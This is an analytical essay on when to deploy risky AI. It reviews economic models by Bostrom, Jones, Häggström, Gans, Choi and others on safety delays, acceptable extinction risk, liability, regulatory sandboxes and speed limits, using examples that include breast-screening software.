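In this model, a regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe across three companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. To keep both promises, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, after a 12-month wait this development takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

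Gan sets the monthly value of services at the square root of their quality times the computing power that serves customers. Customers lose when that computing power goes to safety research and when better models arrive late. Their loss depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

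| | Safety research 69% as productive as fitted | Safety research as productive as fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent only on safety research | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customers' share of computing power once development resumes | none | 39% |
| Services lost over two years | all | about half |
| Services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 8% | 8% |

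The 13 percent is not a worst case. If safety research is 69 percent as productive as the fitted value, the regulator can only just keep both promises with this kind of policy. Below 57 percent, no policy would let it keep both, so it has to accept more danger or a longer delay.

The five-year losses look small because services grow so quickly in the model. Full-speed services over five years are worth almost 14 times as much as those over the first two, so losing everything for two years removes only about 7 percent of the five-year total. The rest of the 13 percent loss comes from the next six months, before development is complete. Gan assumes that customers then get exactly what they would have had without the slowdown. The calculation does not count patients who die while they wait.

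Gan describes these magnitudes as judgements, not estimates. The policy in the first column is also extreme, since it cuts customers off for two and a half years. In contrast, the common rule in the racing model left customers with more computing power than the race did.

### A one-year delay in breast screening

In MASAI, screening with the software found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose a programme screens a million women a year and would eventually use the software for all of them. As in the hospital example, delaying adoption by a year loses one year of full use, so the programme would miss roughly 1,400 cancers that the software would have helped it find.

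The number of deaths is the 1,400 cancers multiplied by the share that would have become dangerous and by the amount that finding them earlier reduces the risk of death. If half would have become dangerous and finding them earlier cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, the delay causes 35 deaths. Both the half and the 5 points are guesses. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Deaths caused by the delay |
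| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cancers found | 450 | 1,400 | 2,550 | 11 to 64 |
| Share that would have become dangerous | 15% | 50% | 100% | 11 to 70 |
| Reduction in the risk of death | 1 point | 5 points | 15 points | 7 to 105 |

The first range is the trial's margin of error. The low figure for dangerous cancers counts only those that would have surfaced as interval cancers. The trial gives no estimate of the reduction in the risk of death. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports about 2.3 million new cases of breast cancer and 0.7 million deaths a year worldwide, which is about 30 deaths per 100 cases. Many of those deaths occur where treatment is poor, so the high figure for that reduction is half that ratio.

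The estimate is most sensitive to the reduction in the risk of death. Measuring that reduction would require following women for many years, by which time the software would have changed. The delay causes less than one death with all three assumptions at their lowest and about 380 with all three at their highest. MASAI also covered only one screening per woman, and later rounds may find fewer extra cancers because the first has already caught them.

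The delay also spares 700 women unnecessary treatment if half of the extra cancers are harmless. If 85 percent are harmless, it spares almost 1,200 and causes about 11 deaths. The time AI would save radiologists is more certain. When two radiologists read each mammogram, a million mammograms require two million readings, so a 44 percent reduction would save about 880,000 readings in the year.

Sweden screened the last women in the trial in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A programme that waited for them would have delayed deployment by about three years and lost 105 lives on the middle assumptions. It would have learned that the software was unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 18 percent, or about 320 a year.

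## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

Waiting three years for trial results on breast-screening software might lead to about a hundred more deaths in a large programme. Much more powerful AI could do far more good, perhaps curing most diseases, but it could also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for such benefits, and how long it would be worth waiting for that chance to fall. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, though Bostrom leaves the exact definition open.

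Some opponents of rapid development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die anyway without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will probably die within a century unless medicine advances enormously. The risk of launching superintelligence should therefore be compared with the risk of going without it, not with perfect safety.

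In the paper, Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for a separate analysis and says his results do not by themselves support any policy.

### The risk that a longer life could justify

Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it kills everyone immediately with probability x, the average remaining life after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

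x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the highest acceptable risk would be two thirds.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. A patient who would accept a 90 percent risk rather than go without surgery would still wait a month for a surgeon who could halve that risk. The 97 percent figure is therefore the right limit only if waiting would not make superintelligence safer.

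### How long to wait

Let P be the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Suppose safety research reduces P at a rate of g a year, while people die at a rate of m a year. If life after a successful launch would be so long that the years before it hardly count, the best time to launch is when a living person has the greatest chance of reaching that life.

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of gP. But it also costs the lives of people who would have benefited if an earlier launch had succeeded, at a rate of m(1 − P). Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the time to launch is when

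P/(1 − P) = m/g, or P = m/(m + g).

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, so he sets m at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If g is 10 percent, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to 20 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes about nine years.

The full formula in Bostrom's appendix also counts the years that people live before the launch. It gives a wait of

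t = (1/r) ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where P₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. In the same example the wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19 percent, so the simpler rule is close. The next table gives more of the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the risk at launch calculated from the formula.

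| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

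The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody knows. If it makes little progress, most people now alive will die before the launch becomes much safer, so someone who counts only those people should accept a very high risk of catastrophe. If it progresses rapidly, even a 5 percent risk is worth reducing before launch.

Once the benefits are large, increasing them further has little effect on how long it is best to wait before launching. The simple rule leaves out the length and quality of life after launch because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits whatever their size. Raising the promised lifespan from 1,400 years to 10,000 would increase the acceptable risk if the only choice were to launch now or never, but it would hardly shorten the best wait.

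The death rate matters more, and 2.5 percent seems too high. If 170,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people die each day, the rate is about 0.8 percent a year. An average of 40 remaining years is consistent with this lower rate because most people are far from old age. With m at 0.8 percent, the simple rule gives a wait of 19 years instead of nine, and a risk at launch of 7 percent instead of 20 percent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait somewhat, but the rate will not reach 2.5 percent for decades.

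Bostrom also varies the assumptions about what people value. In the case with a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, caring 3 percent less about each successive year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because it reduces the value of a very long life. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan raises it to 8.4 years.

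People would also disagree depending on their age and health. Under the simple rule, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction today, while a healthy 20-year-old would want to wait decades. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

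### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists, and the risk of catastrophe falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that.

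If the initial risk is 50 percent, it drops to about 35 percent in less than four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years. It is best to launch at that point, because another five years would only lower the risk to 20 percent. The best pause is under four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. All these pauses end exactly when research slows down in the scenario, so their lengths follow from the assumed dates and are not evidence of how long a real pause should last.

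If the system would otherwise take another five years to build, it can be best to build it sooner and then pause. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety research improving by only 5 percent a year until the system exists, the ideal is to have the system immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and deploy it carefully. This differs from the proposals to slow development, and it depends on the finished system being safe to keep in a laboratory. If the system could escape or cause harm during the pause, building it sooner would also bring that danger forward.

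Using test results to decide when to launch is also better than a fixed pause. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and assumes that the developer initially has no idea whether that risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because developers can launch early when a system keeps passing, but the risk is slightly higher.

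Bostrom thinks the least troublesome way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, which in the scenario above would cover the rapid progress at the start but not the whole 1.3 years. A government moratorium could last longer, though he warns that it might become permanent, push development into secret military projects, or end in a sudden jump because chips had kept improving.

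Competition also leads a company that cares only about winning to accept more risk. Suppose that in each year of waiting it has a 30 percent chance of losing the prize to a rival, on top of the 2.5 percent death rate. Its m is then 32.5 percent, and with g at 10 percent it would launch at any risk below 76 percent. The people alive at the time would want it to wait until the risk had fallen to 20 percent.

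### When humanity's survival comes first

The same rule gives a very different answer if the aim is for humanity to survive, no matter who is alive to see it. The drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, will wipe out humanity first. Bostrom cites Binder (2021) for an early model of this trade-off, in which the best time to launch is when the gain from further safety progress equals the background risk of extinction.

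If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and g is still 10 percent, the launch should wait until P falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. If P starts at 50 percent, this takes about 39 years. The table compares the two waits, using the 2.5 percent death rate.

| Launch | Risk at launch | People now alive who live to see it | Chance that someone now alive gets the longer life | Chance that humanity survives |
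| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 38% | 37% | 95% |

A person who wanted only to live as long as possible would rather launch now, at even odds of survival, than wait 39 years. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would think it reckless to launch after nine years, when the chance of extinction is still one in five, to spare people now alive another 30 years of waiting.

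Slower safety research widens the disagreement. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the person-affecting rule would favour an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk, while the survival rule would favour waiting about 170 years. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the right pace.

Bostrom argued for safety over speed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Each year of delay in settling space could prevent an enormous number of future lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

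By this standard, waiting 10 million years for superintelligence would lose little of the benefit through delay alone, but at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly die out in the meantime. In the example, this risk limits the wait to 39 years.

The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against the chance that those people would die too soon to benefit, and the 2026 paper works out that balance.

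Safer medical advances could bring the two standards closer together. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI halved the death rate from 2.5 to 1.25 percent a year, the wait under the person-affecting standard would rise from nine to 15 years. Releasing useful medical AI quickly would then make it easier to wait for more dangerous systems. If nearly finished systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the wait would fall to four years.

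### Wealth compared with longer life

AI might make people much richer without helping them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk greater wealth alone could justify. In the first of his two models, society uses an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He stresses that the 1 percent figure is made up.

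Using the AI for another year adds benefits worth 10 percent of consumption but loses 1 percent of the value of life. Jones values each year of life at about six years' consumption, so the loss is about 6 percent of consumption and the AI is worth using at first. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

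When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. A year of life is then worth ten times a year's consumption only after people have become 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is about one in three.

If γ is 2, extra money loses its value so quickly that well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the AI carried a 2 percent risk each year instead of 1 percent, society should not use it at all, even with γ at 1, because the benefit of the first year would be smaller than the expected harm.

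In the second model, the risk occurs once, at the start, and growth then rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year. Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risk.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
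| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for γ near 1 unappealing and notes that many economists prefer higher values. At those values, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk, while doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of more than 25%. A longer life offsets the risk of death directly, without being subject to the limit on how much extra wealth can improve a life.

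A simple calculation explains most of that quarter. With a discount rate of 1 percent and a death rate of 1 percent, people in effect value each year of life 2 percent less than the year before. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5 percent and makes the rest of their lives worth a third more. A 25 percent risk of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain.

The case for accepting a large risk of extinction depends almost entirely on medicine. An AI that wrote all the world's software and made everyone rich, but left people dying at the same age, could justify a risk of only a few percent. To justify a larger risk, a developer would need to explain why safer medical AI could not achieve much of the same gain in lifespan.

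In this model, caring more about the distant future can favour either caution or risk-taking. If AI only increases wealth, lowering the discount rate pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

The apparent contradiction with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares using the AI now with never using it. If people could wait and get the same longer lives later at a lower risk, future generations would lose little from the delay. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and that his cutoffs apply once the risk can't be reduced further. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to let society pause, and the results from a later correction to the code include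 cases where pausing is best.

### Who may accept the risk

A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation because the patient has agreed to it. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does not ask for everyone's agreement, because if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project. He wants democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue. He draws a comparison with a taxi driver who at least asks the passengers before trying to save five minutes by jumping over an opening bridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

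Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. A patient who would die during a nine-year pause might gladly accept the risk of launching, but a younger majority could outvote that patient. This is a good reason to let voters weigh the dangers of launching and waiting, and to consider who would bear each. But it does not entitle a company to decide for everyone, especially one that would profit from the launch.

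People who accept some risk of catastrophe may not realise how often they would have to take it. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If developers applied that limit to each new model separately, and each model added a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A limit on acceptable risk must therefore cover the whole series of releases.

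Häggström also doubts that people value extra centuries as much as the calculations imply. He expects most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for such reluctance, using estimates from health economics, but this changes his results little. With his middle estimate, someone choosing between 40 years and a gamble on 1,400 would still accept a 93 percent risk of immediate death. Because the estimates come from research on choices about health, they may be a poor guide to how people value lifespans that nobody has experienced.

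Some people may feel that about 70 years make a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom agrees that this view would justify waiting much longer, but thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not show that they would risk their remaining years for another thousand.

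### The people who would never be born

Leaving out future generations affects the answer more than any of these adjustments. Häggström objects that many people now alive care about what happens after their deaths, so even an analysis limited to existing people should count that concern. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, arguing that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren may roughly cancel young people's wish to save their grandparents. But his argument covers only living relatives, and most parents presumably also care whether their children can have children.

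A critic who commented on the paper online compared the launch to a gamble in which someone could give 3 percent of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 percent. Each person would have the same chance of dying as in the launch at 97 percent risk, and the go/no-go calculation treats the two as equal. Most people would find the killing monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think the launch worse.

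Bostrom replied that 97 percent is the risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies weaken the comparison with murder but don't address the point about survivors. That point also applies to the later models, in which launching at a risk of about 20 percent can be best. Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his own work, which treats the death of 10 percent of the population as being as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

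Bostrom's broader defence is that the person-affecting view is one component of a fuller view of what matters, and that it is useful to work out what each component implies. Under the simple rule, someone who gave equal weight to a living person's chance of the longer life and to humanity's chance of survival would wait about 16 years in the earlier example, until the risk was just under 10 percent. That is half the risk that the person-affecting rule allows and about ten times what the survival rule allows.

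## What standard to use when the probability of catastrophe is disputed

Bostrom's and Jones's formulas give the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting, but they can settle an argument only between people who agree on how large the risk is, and experts do not. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about the dangers of AI, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Insurance premiums might have provided a neutral estimate, but some large insurers have tried to exclude AI from companies' policies.

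### A test for immediate release

The two-firm model of Choi and colleagues can show how much this disagreement matters. Suppose the two firms' risks are perfectly correlated, and let S = 1 + C be the total benefit that a safe technology produces per period. As before, λ is the probability that the systems are unsafe, β the share of unsafe systems that tests catch, δ the weight on the second period and D the harm.

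If both firms deploy now, society expects

(1 − λ)(1 + δ)S − λD.

If both test first and deploy only after a clean result, society expects

δ[(1 − λ)S − λ(1 − β²)D],

where 1 − β² is the chance that at least one firm's test misses the flaw. Deploying now is therefore better when

D/S < (1 − λ)/(λ[1 − δ(1 − β²)]).

The ratio D/S is the harm an unsafe system would cause divided by the benefit a safe one produces in one period. If a period is a year and the ratio is 50, an unsafe system would destroy as much value as a safe one produces in 50 years. The table assumes that the two years count equally and that tests catch 90 percent of unsafe systems. In the last column, the harm is so large that release isn't worthwhile even if the system passes its tests.

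| Probability that the systems are unsafe | Release now if D/S is | Test first if D/S is | Never release if D/S is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | below 1,233 | 1,233 to 5,258 | above 5,258 |
| 1% | below 122 | 122 to 521 | above 521 |
| 10% | below 11 | 11 to 47 | above 47 |

Doubling the benefit doubles the harm that society should tolerate, whereas lowering the estimated risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent raises the tolerable harm 111-fold. Narrowing the range of credible risk estimates would therefore do much more to settle the argument than proving that AI was twice as useful as everyone thought.

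If the firms pooled their test results, as in the earlier example, and the risk were 1 percent, testing first would be best for any ratio between 100 and 9,900. Society could then safely use many systems that it should reject when firms keep their results private.

### The same delay judged on two estimates

Suppose that D/S is 30 and that both firms hold their systems back for a year of tests. Society loses about three quarters of a year's benefit from the delay if the risk is 1 percent, but gains about one and a half years' benefit if the risk is 10 percent. A critic therefore cannot call the delay too cautious without first choosing an estimate of the risk.

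The two options are equally good at a risk of about 4 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is either 1 or 10 percent should therefore prefer to wait if they give the 10 percent estimate more than about a one-in-three chance of being right.

Averaging the estimates in this way gives the high ones a lot of influence, so an optimist has to be very confident to ignore them. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is about 1.1 percent, and the highest ratio for immediate release falls from 1,233 to 112.

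Competition makes much less difference than the dispute over the probability of catastrophe. If liability is set at L = D/S, which is 30 here, release at risks below 4 percent is also in the firms' joint interest. With a small first-mover advantage (k = 0.55), neither of two competing firms deploys early if the risk is above 3.7 percent. With a large one (k = 0.9), both may deploy at risks of up to 5.7 percent. People who accuse companies of free-riding and people who accuse the same companies of racing may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the systems are.

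### If withdrawal does not stop the harm

The test assumes that firms withdraw an unsafe system after one year and that the harm then ends. If nobody can withdraw it and it does the same harm again in the second year, the limit on D/S becomes

(1 − λ)/(λ[1 + δβ²]).

At a risk of 1 percent, this lowers the limit from 122 to 55 years of benefit. If the harm lasted 50 years whenever it began, the limit of 122 would apply to the total over those years. Immediate release would then be justified only if each year's harm was below about 2.4 years of benefit.

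One remedy that Choi and colleagues suggest is public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reduce the first mover's advantage and so discourage racing. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the policy could make early release more dangerous even as it makes firms less eager to release early.

### When delay teaches nothing

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on how they learn. (Gans and Gan, who modelled racing labs, are different authors.) In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning about harms only through use. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive,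 Sam Altman, takes a similar view, saying that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

Suppose a year of use by everyone produces a benefit of 1 from a technology, but also does damage of 10 if the technology is harmful, which has a 15 percent chance of being true. A year of full use then has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But people also learn from that year whether the technology is harmful, and there is an 85 percent chance that they can safely use it for another year. Over two years the expected value is −0.5 + 0.85 = 0.35. If people instead waited a year, they would face the same decision with no new information.

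In general, with a benefit of b, damage of d and a weight of δ on the second year, immediate release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

That is 18 percent in the example, compared with 10 percent if use taught people nothing. (The 2024 manuscript by Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it lists imply a plus sign.) At a risk of 15 percent, waiting would be better if laboratory tests could catch at least 63 percent of harmful technologies during the year.

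The answer also depends on whether people can stop using the technology. The next table uses the same payoffs. "Irreversible" means that existing users cannot stop, though a regulator can prevent the technology from spreading further. The chance of noticing the harm in the first year equals the share of people using the technology.

| Chance that it is harmful | Best share of users in the first year, if reversible | Best share of users in the first year, if irreversible |
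| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 64% |
| 11% | 100% | 45% |
| 15% | 100% | none |
| 20% | none | none |

If nobody could learn more about the risk, the best policy would be to release the technology to everyone when the risk is below 10 percent and to nobody when it is above. When use is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful, because a partial release may reveal the harm before everyone has adopted the technology. It also makes a moderate pessimist more willing to release the technology to some people, because that is the only way to find out whether it is safe.

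Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in real use, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions use it. By this reasoning, delaying X-ray software to test it on old scans can be very informative, but keeping a chatbot out of schools for a year may reveal little about its effect on pupils.

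Policy partly determines whether harm is reversible. Gans suggests funding alternative designs so that there is something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of light-water nuclear reactors, which became the standard after developers chose them for submarines. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer, but by then they had fallen behind.

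The argument for learning through use is weakest for catastrophes. In this model, releasing a technology to 1 percent of users does 1 percent of the damage. That is reasonable for software that misreads X-rays, but a single user might be able to start an epidemic with an AI system's help. Gans's opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, but if one user could start the disaster, a small experiment may not limit the damage at all.

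### Why taxes fail when developers are optimistic

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. The developer then expects to pay for exactly the harm the regulator expects, and so makes the choice the regulator would have made.

Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 5, all of which goes to the developer, and could cause harm of 1,000. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 1 percent, so the expected harm is 10 and the system should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent. Even if it has to pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only 1, so it releases the system.

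Charging ten times the harm would correct for this optimism, but it would also lead a developer that shared the regulator's view to hold back good systems. If a system could cause harm of only 100, its expected harm would be 1 and it should be released, but this developer would expect to pay 10. To avoid this, the regulator would need a different rate for each developer, based on what that developer really believed. Developers would then have reason to exaggerate their worry, because pessimists would pay a lower rate. No finite charge would deter a developer that thought the risk was zero.

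*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that holding firms liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because a ban can stop people from learning that the technology is safe. But its model assumes that everyone agrees on the probability of harm, and liability looks much worse when developers and regulators disagree about it.

### Release or sandbox, then release or withdraw

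Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first uses its own estimates to decide whether the expected benefit of full release exceeds the expected harm. If so, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may release it only to a limited number of users, in a "sandbox". After seeing the results of this trial, the regulator repeats the calculation and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

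The best number of test users is

κ × min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)), 1}.

Here N is the population and κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to produce information. The parameter α, which is below 1, determines how quickly smaller tests become informative. Λ is the expected later gain per person from knowing the result, divided by the expected net loss from letting one more person use the system now, each weighted by the importance of its period.

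Suppose N is a million, κ is 100,000, α is ½ and Λ is 0.1. The regulator should allow 25,000 test users, which gives a 50 percent chance of learning about the risk. If the regulator thought the net loss per user was twice as large, it should allow only 6,250, and the chance would fall to 25 percent. The size of the sandbox therefore still depends heavily on the disputed risk.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces regulatory sandboxes to Britain's financial regulator, which let companies test new products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, and the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Companies may also limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal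 risks before wider deployment.

The two-stage rule can stop a developer from going too fast, but because the regulator sets only a maximum number of users, a company that is waiting for its rival to launch can keep waiting. This matters little in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, which has a single developer that captures the whole value of its product to users and is never more pessimistic than society. When users keep much of the benefit, charging the developer for all the harm can make it too cautious, as in the earlier examples.

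A sandbox also doesn't help if even a limited release is irreversible. In that case, Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator permit full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid release otherwise. Applying that rule requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which is still in dispute.

### A speed limit that adapts to new evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes a cap, with no minimum, on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. In the paper's model, people learn both by using the technology and by waiting, and scaling up is irreversible. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, based only on its own evidence, and adjusts later caps as new evidence arrives.

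Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever extra information the firm has. The proof relies on the firm being more willing to take risks than society, either because it captures an unusually large share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm. If such a firm still goes more slowly than the cap allows, it must see a benefit in caution, and society benefits from that caution too. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge.

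Among policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided that the technology has a finite number of possible scales. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches the related result that a sandbox's limit on use should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the firm knows and wants, but not a mistaken estimate of the danger. Gans's example of irreversible use gives a rough idea of how much such a mistake matters. A regulator that put the chance of harm at 8 percent would let 64 percent of users have the technology in the first year, while one that put it at 15 percent would let nobody have it that year. If the regulator overstates the danger, perhaps because it fears blame, its speed limit will be too low.

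The assumption that firms are keen to take risks also excludes many of the cases that critics of slow deployment complain about. In Choi and colleagues' model, the assumption holds only if a firm's liability is at most D/S, the level that matches its incentives to society's. A firm with higher liability may deploy slowly for reasons that don't benefit society, and a speed limit won't make it deploy faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. In hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models was premature.

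### What the regulator has to know

The proposals require different information.

| Policy | What the regulator must estimate | What it need not know | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability for actual harm | The size of the harm after it occurs | The risk in advance | Developers may be too optimistic or unable to pay |
| Early release to learn (Gans) | The risk, whether tests could reveal it, and whether people could stop using the system | What developers believe | A small release may cause the whole disaster |
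| Sandbox, then approval (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Expected benefit and harm per user, and how informative a test would be | What developers believe | It cannot make a reluctant firm release |
| Adaptive speed limit (Koh and Sanguanmoo) | The risk, the benefits and harms at each scale, and how evidence is likely to arrive | What firms know or how keen they are to take risks | The cap is wrong if the regulator misjudges the risk |

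Every policy except liability requires the regulator to estimate the danger before release. A regulator that does not want to rely on a disputed number can look for decisions that would be the same on any credible estimate.

### Different standards for different uses

In the table for the social test, immediate release is best at all three levels of risk if D/S is below 11, and at none of them if D/S is above 1,233. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 can therefore still agree about systems outside that range. This supports the compromise of releasing systems quickly when their possible harm is limited and easy to notice, and slowly otherwise.

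In the earlier liability example, a flaw in the X-ray software would cause harm of 20, compared with a yearly benefit of 5, so D/S is 4. Society should release the software immediately unless the chance of a flaw is above about 24 percent. The general-purpose model has the same yearly benefit but could cause harm of 10,000, so D/S is 2,000. Someone who put the risk at 0.1 percent would test the model first, and someone who put it at 1 or 10 percent would never release it.

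The compromise is consistent with Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is usually not enough. It also means patients do not have to wait for useful software while experts argue over whether some other system could cause a disaster.

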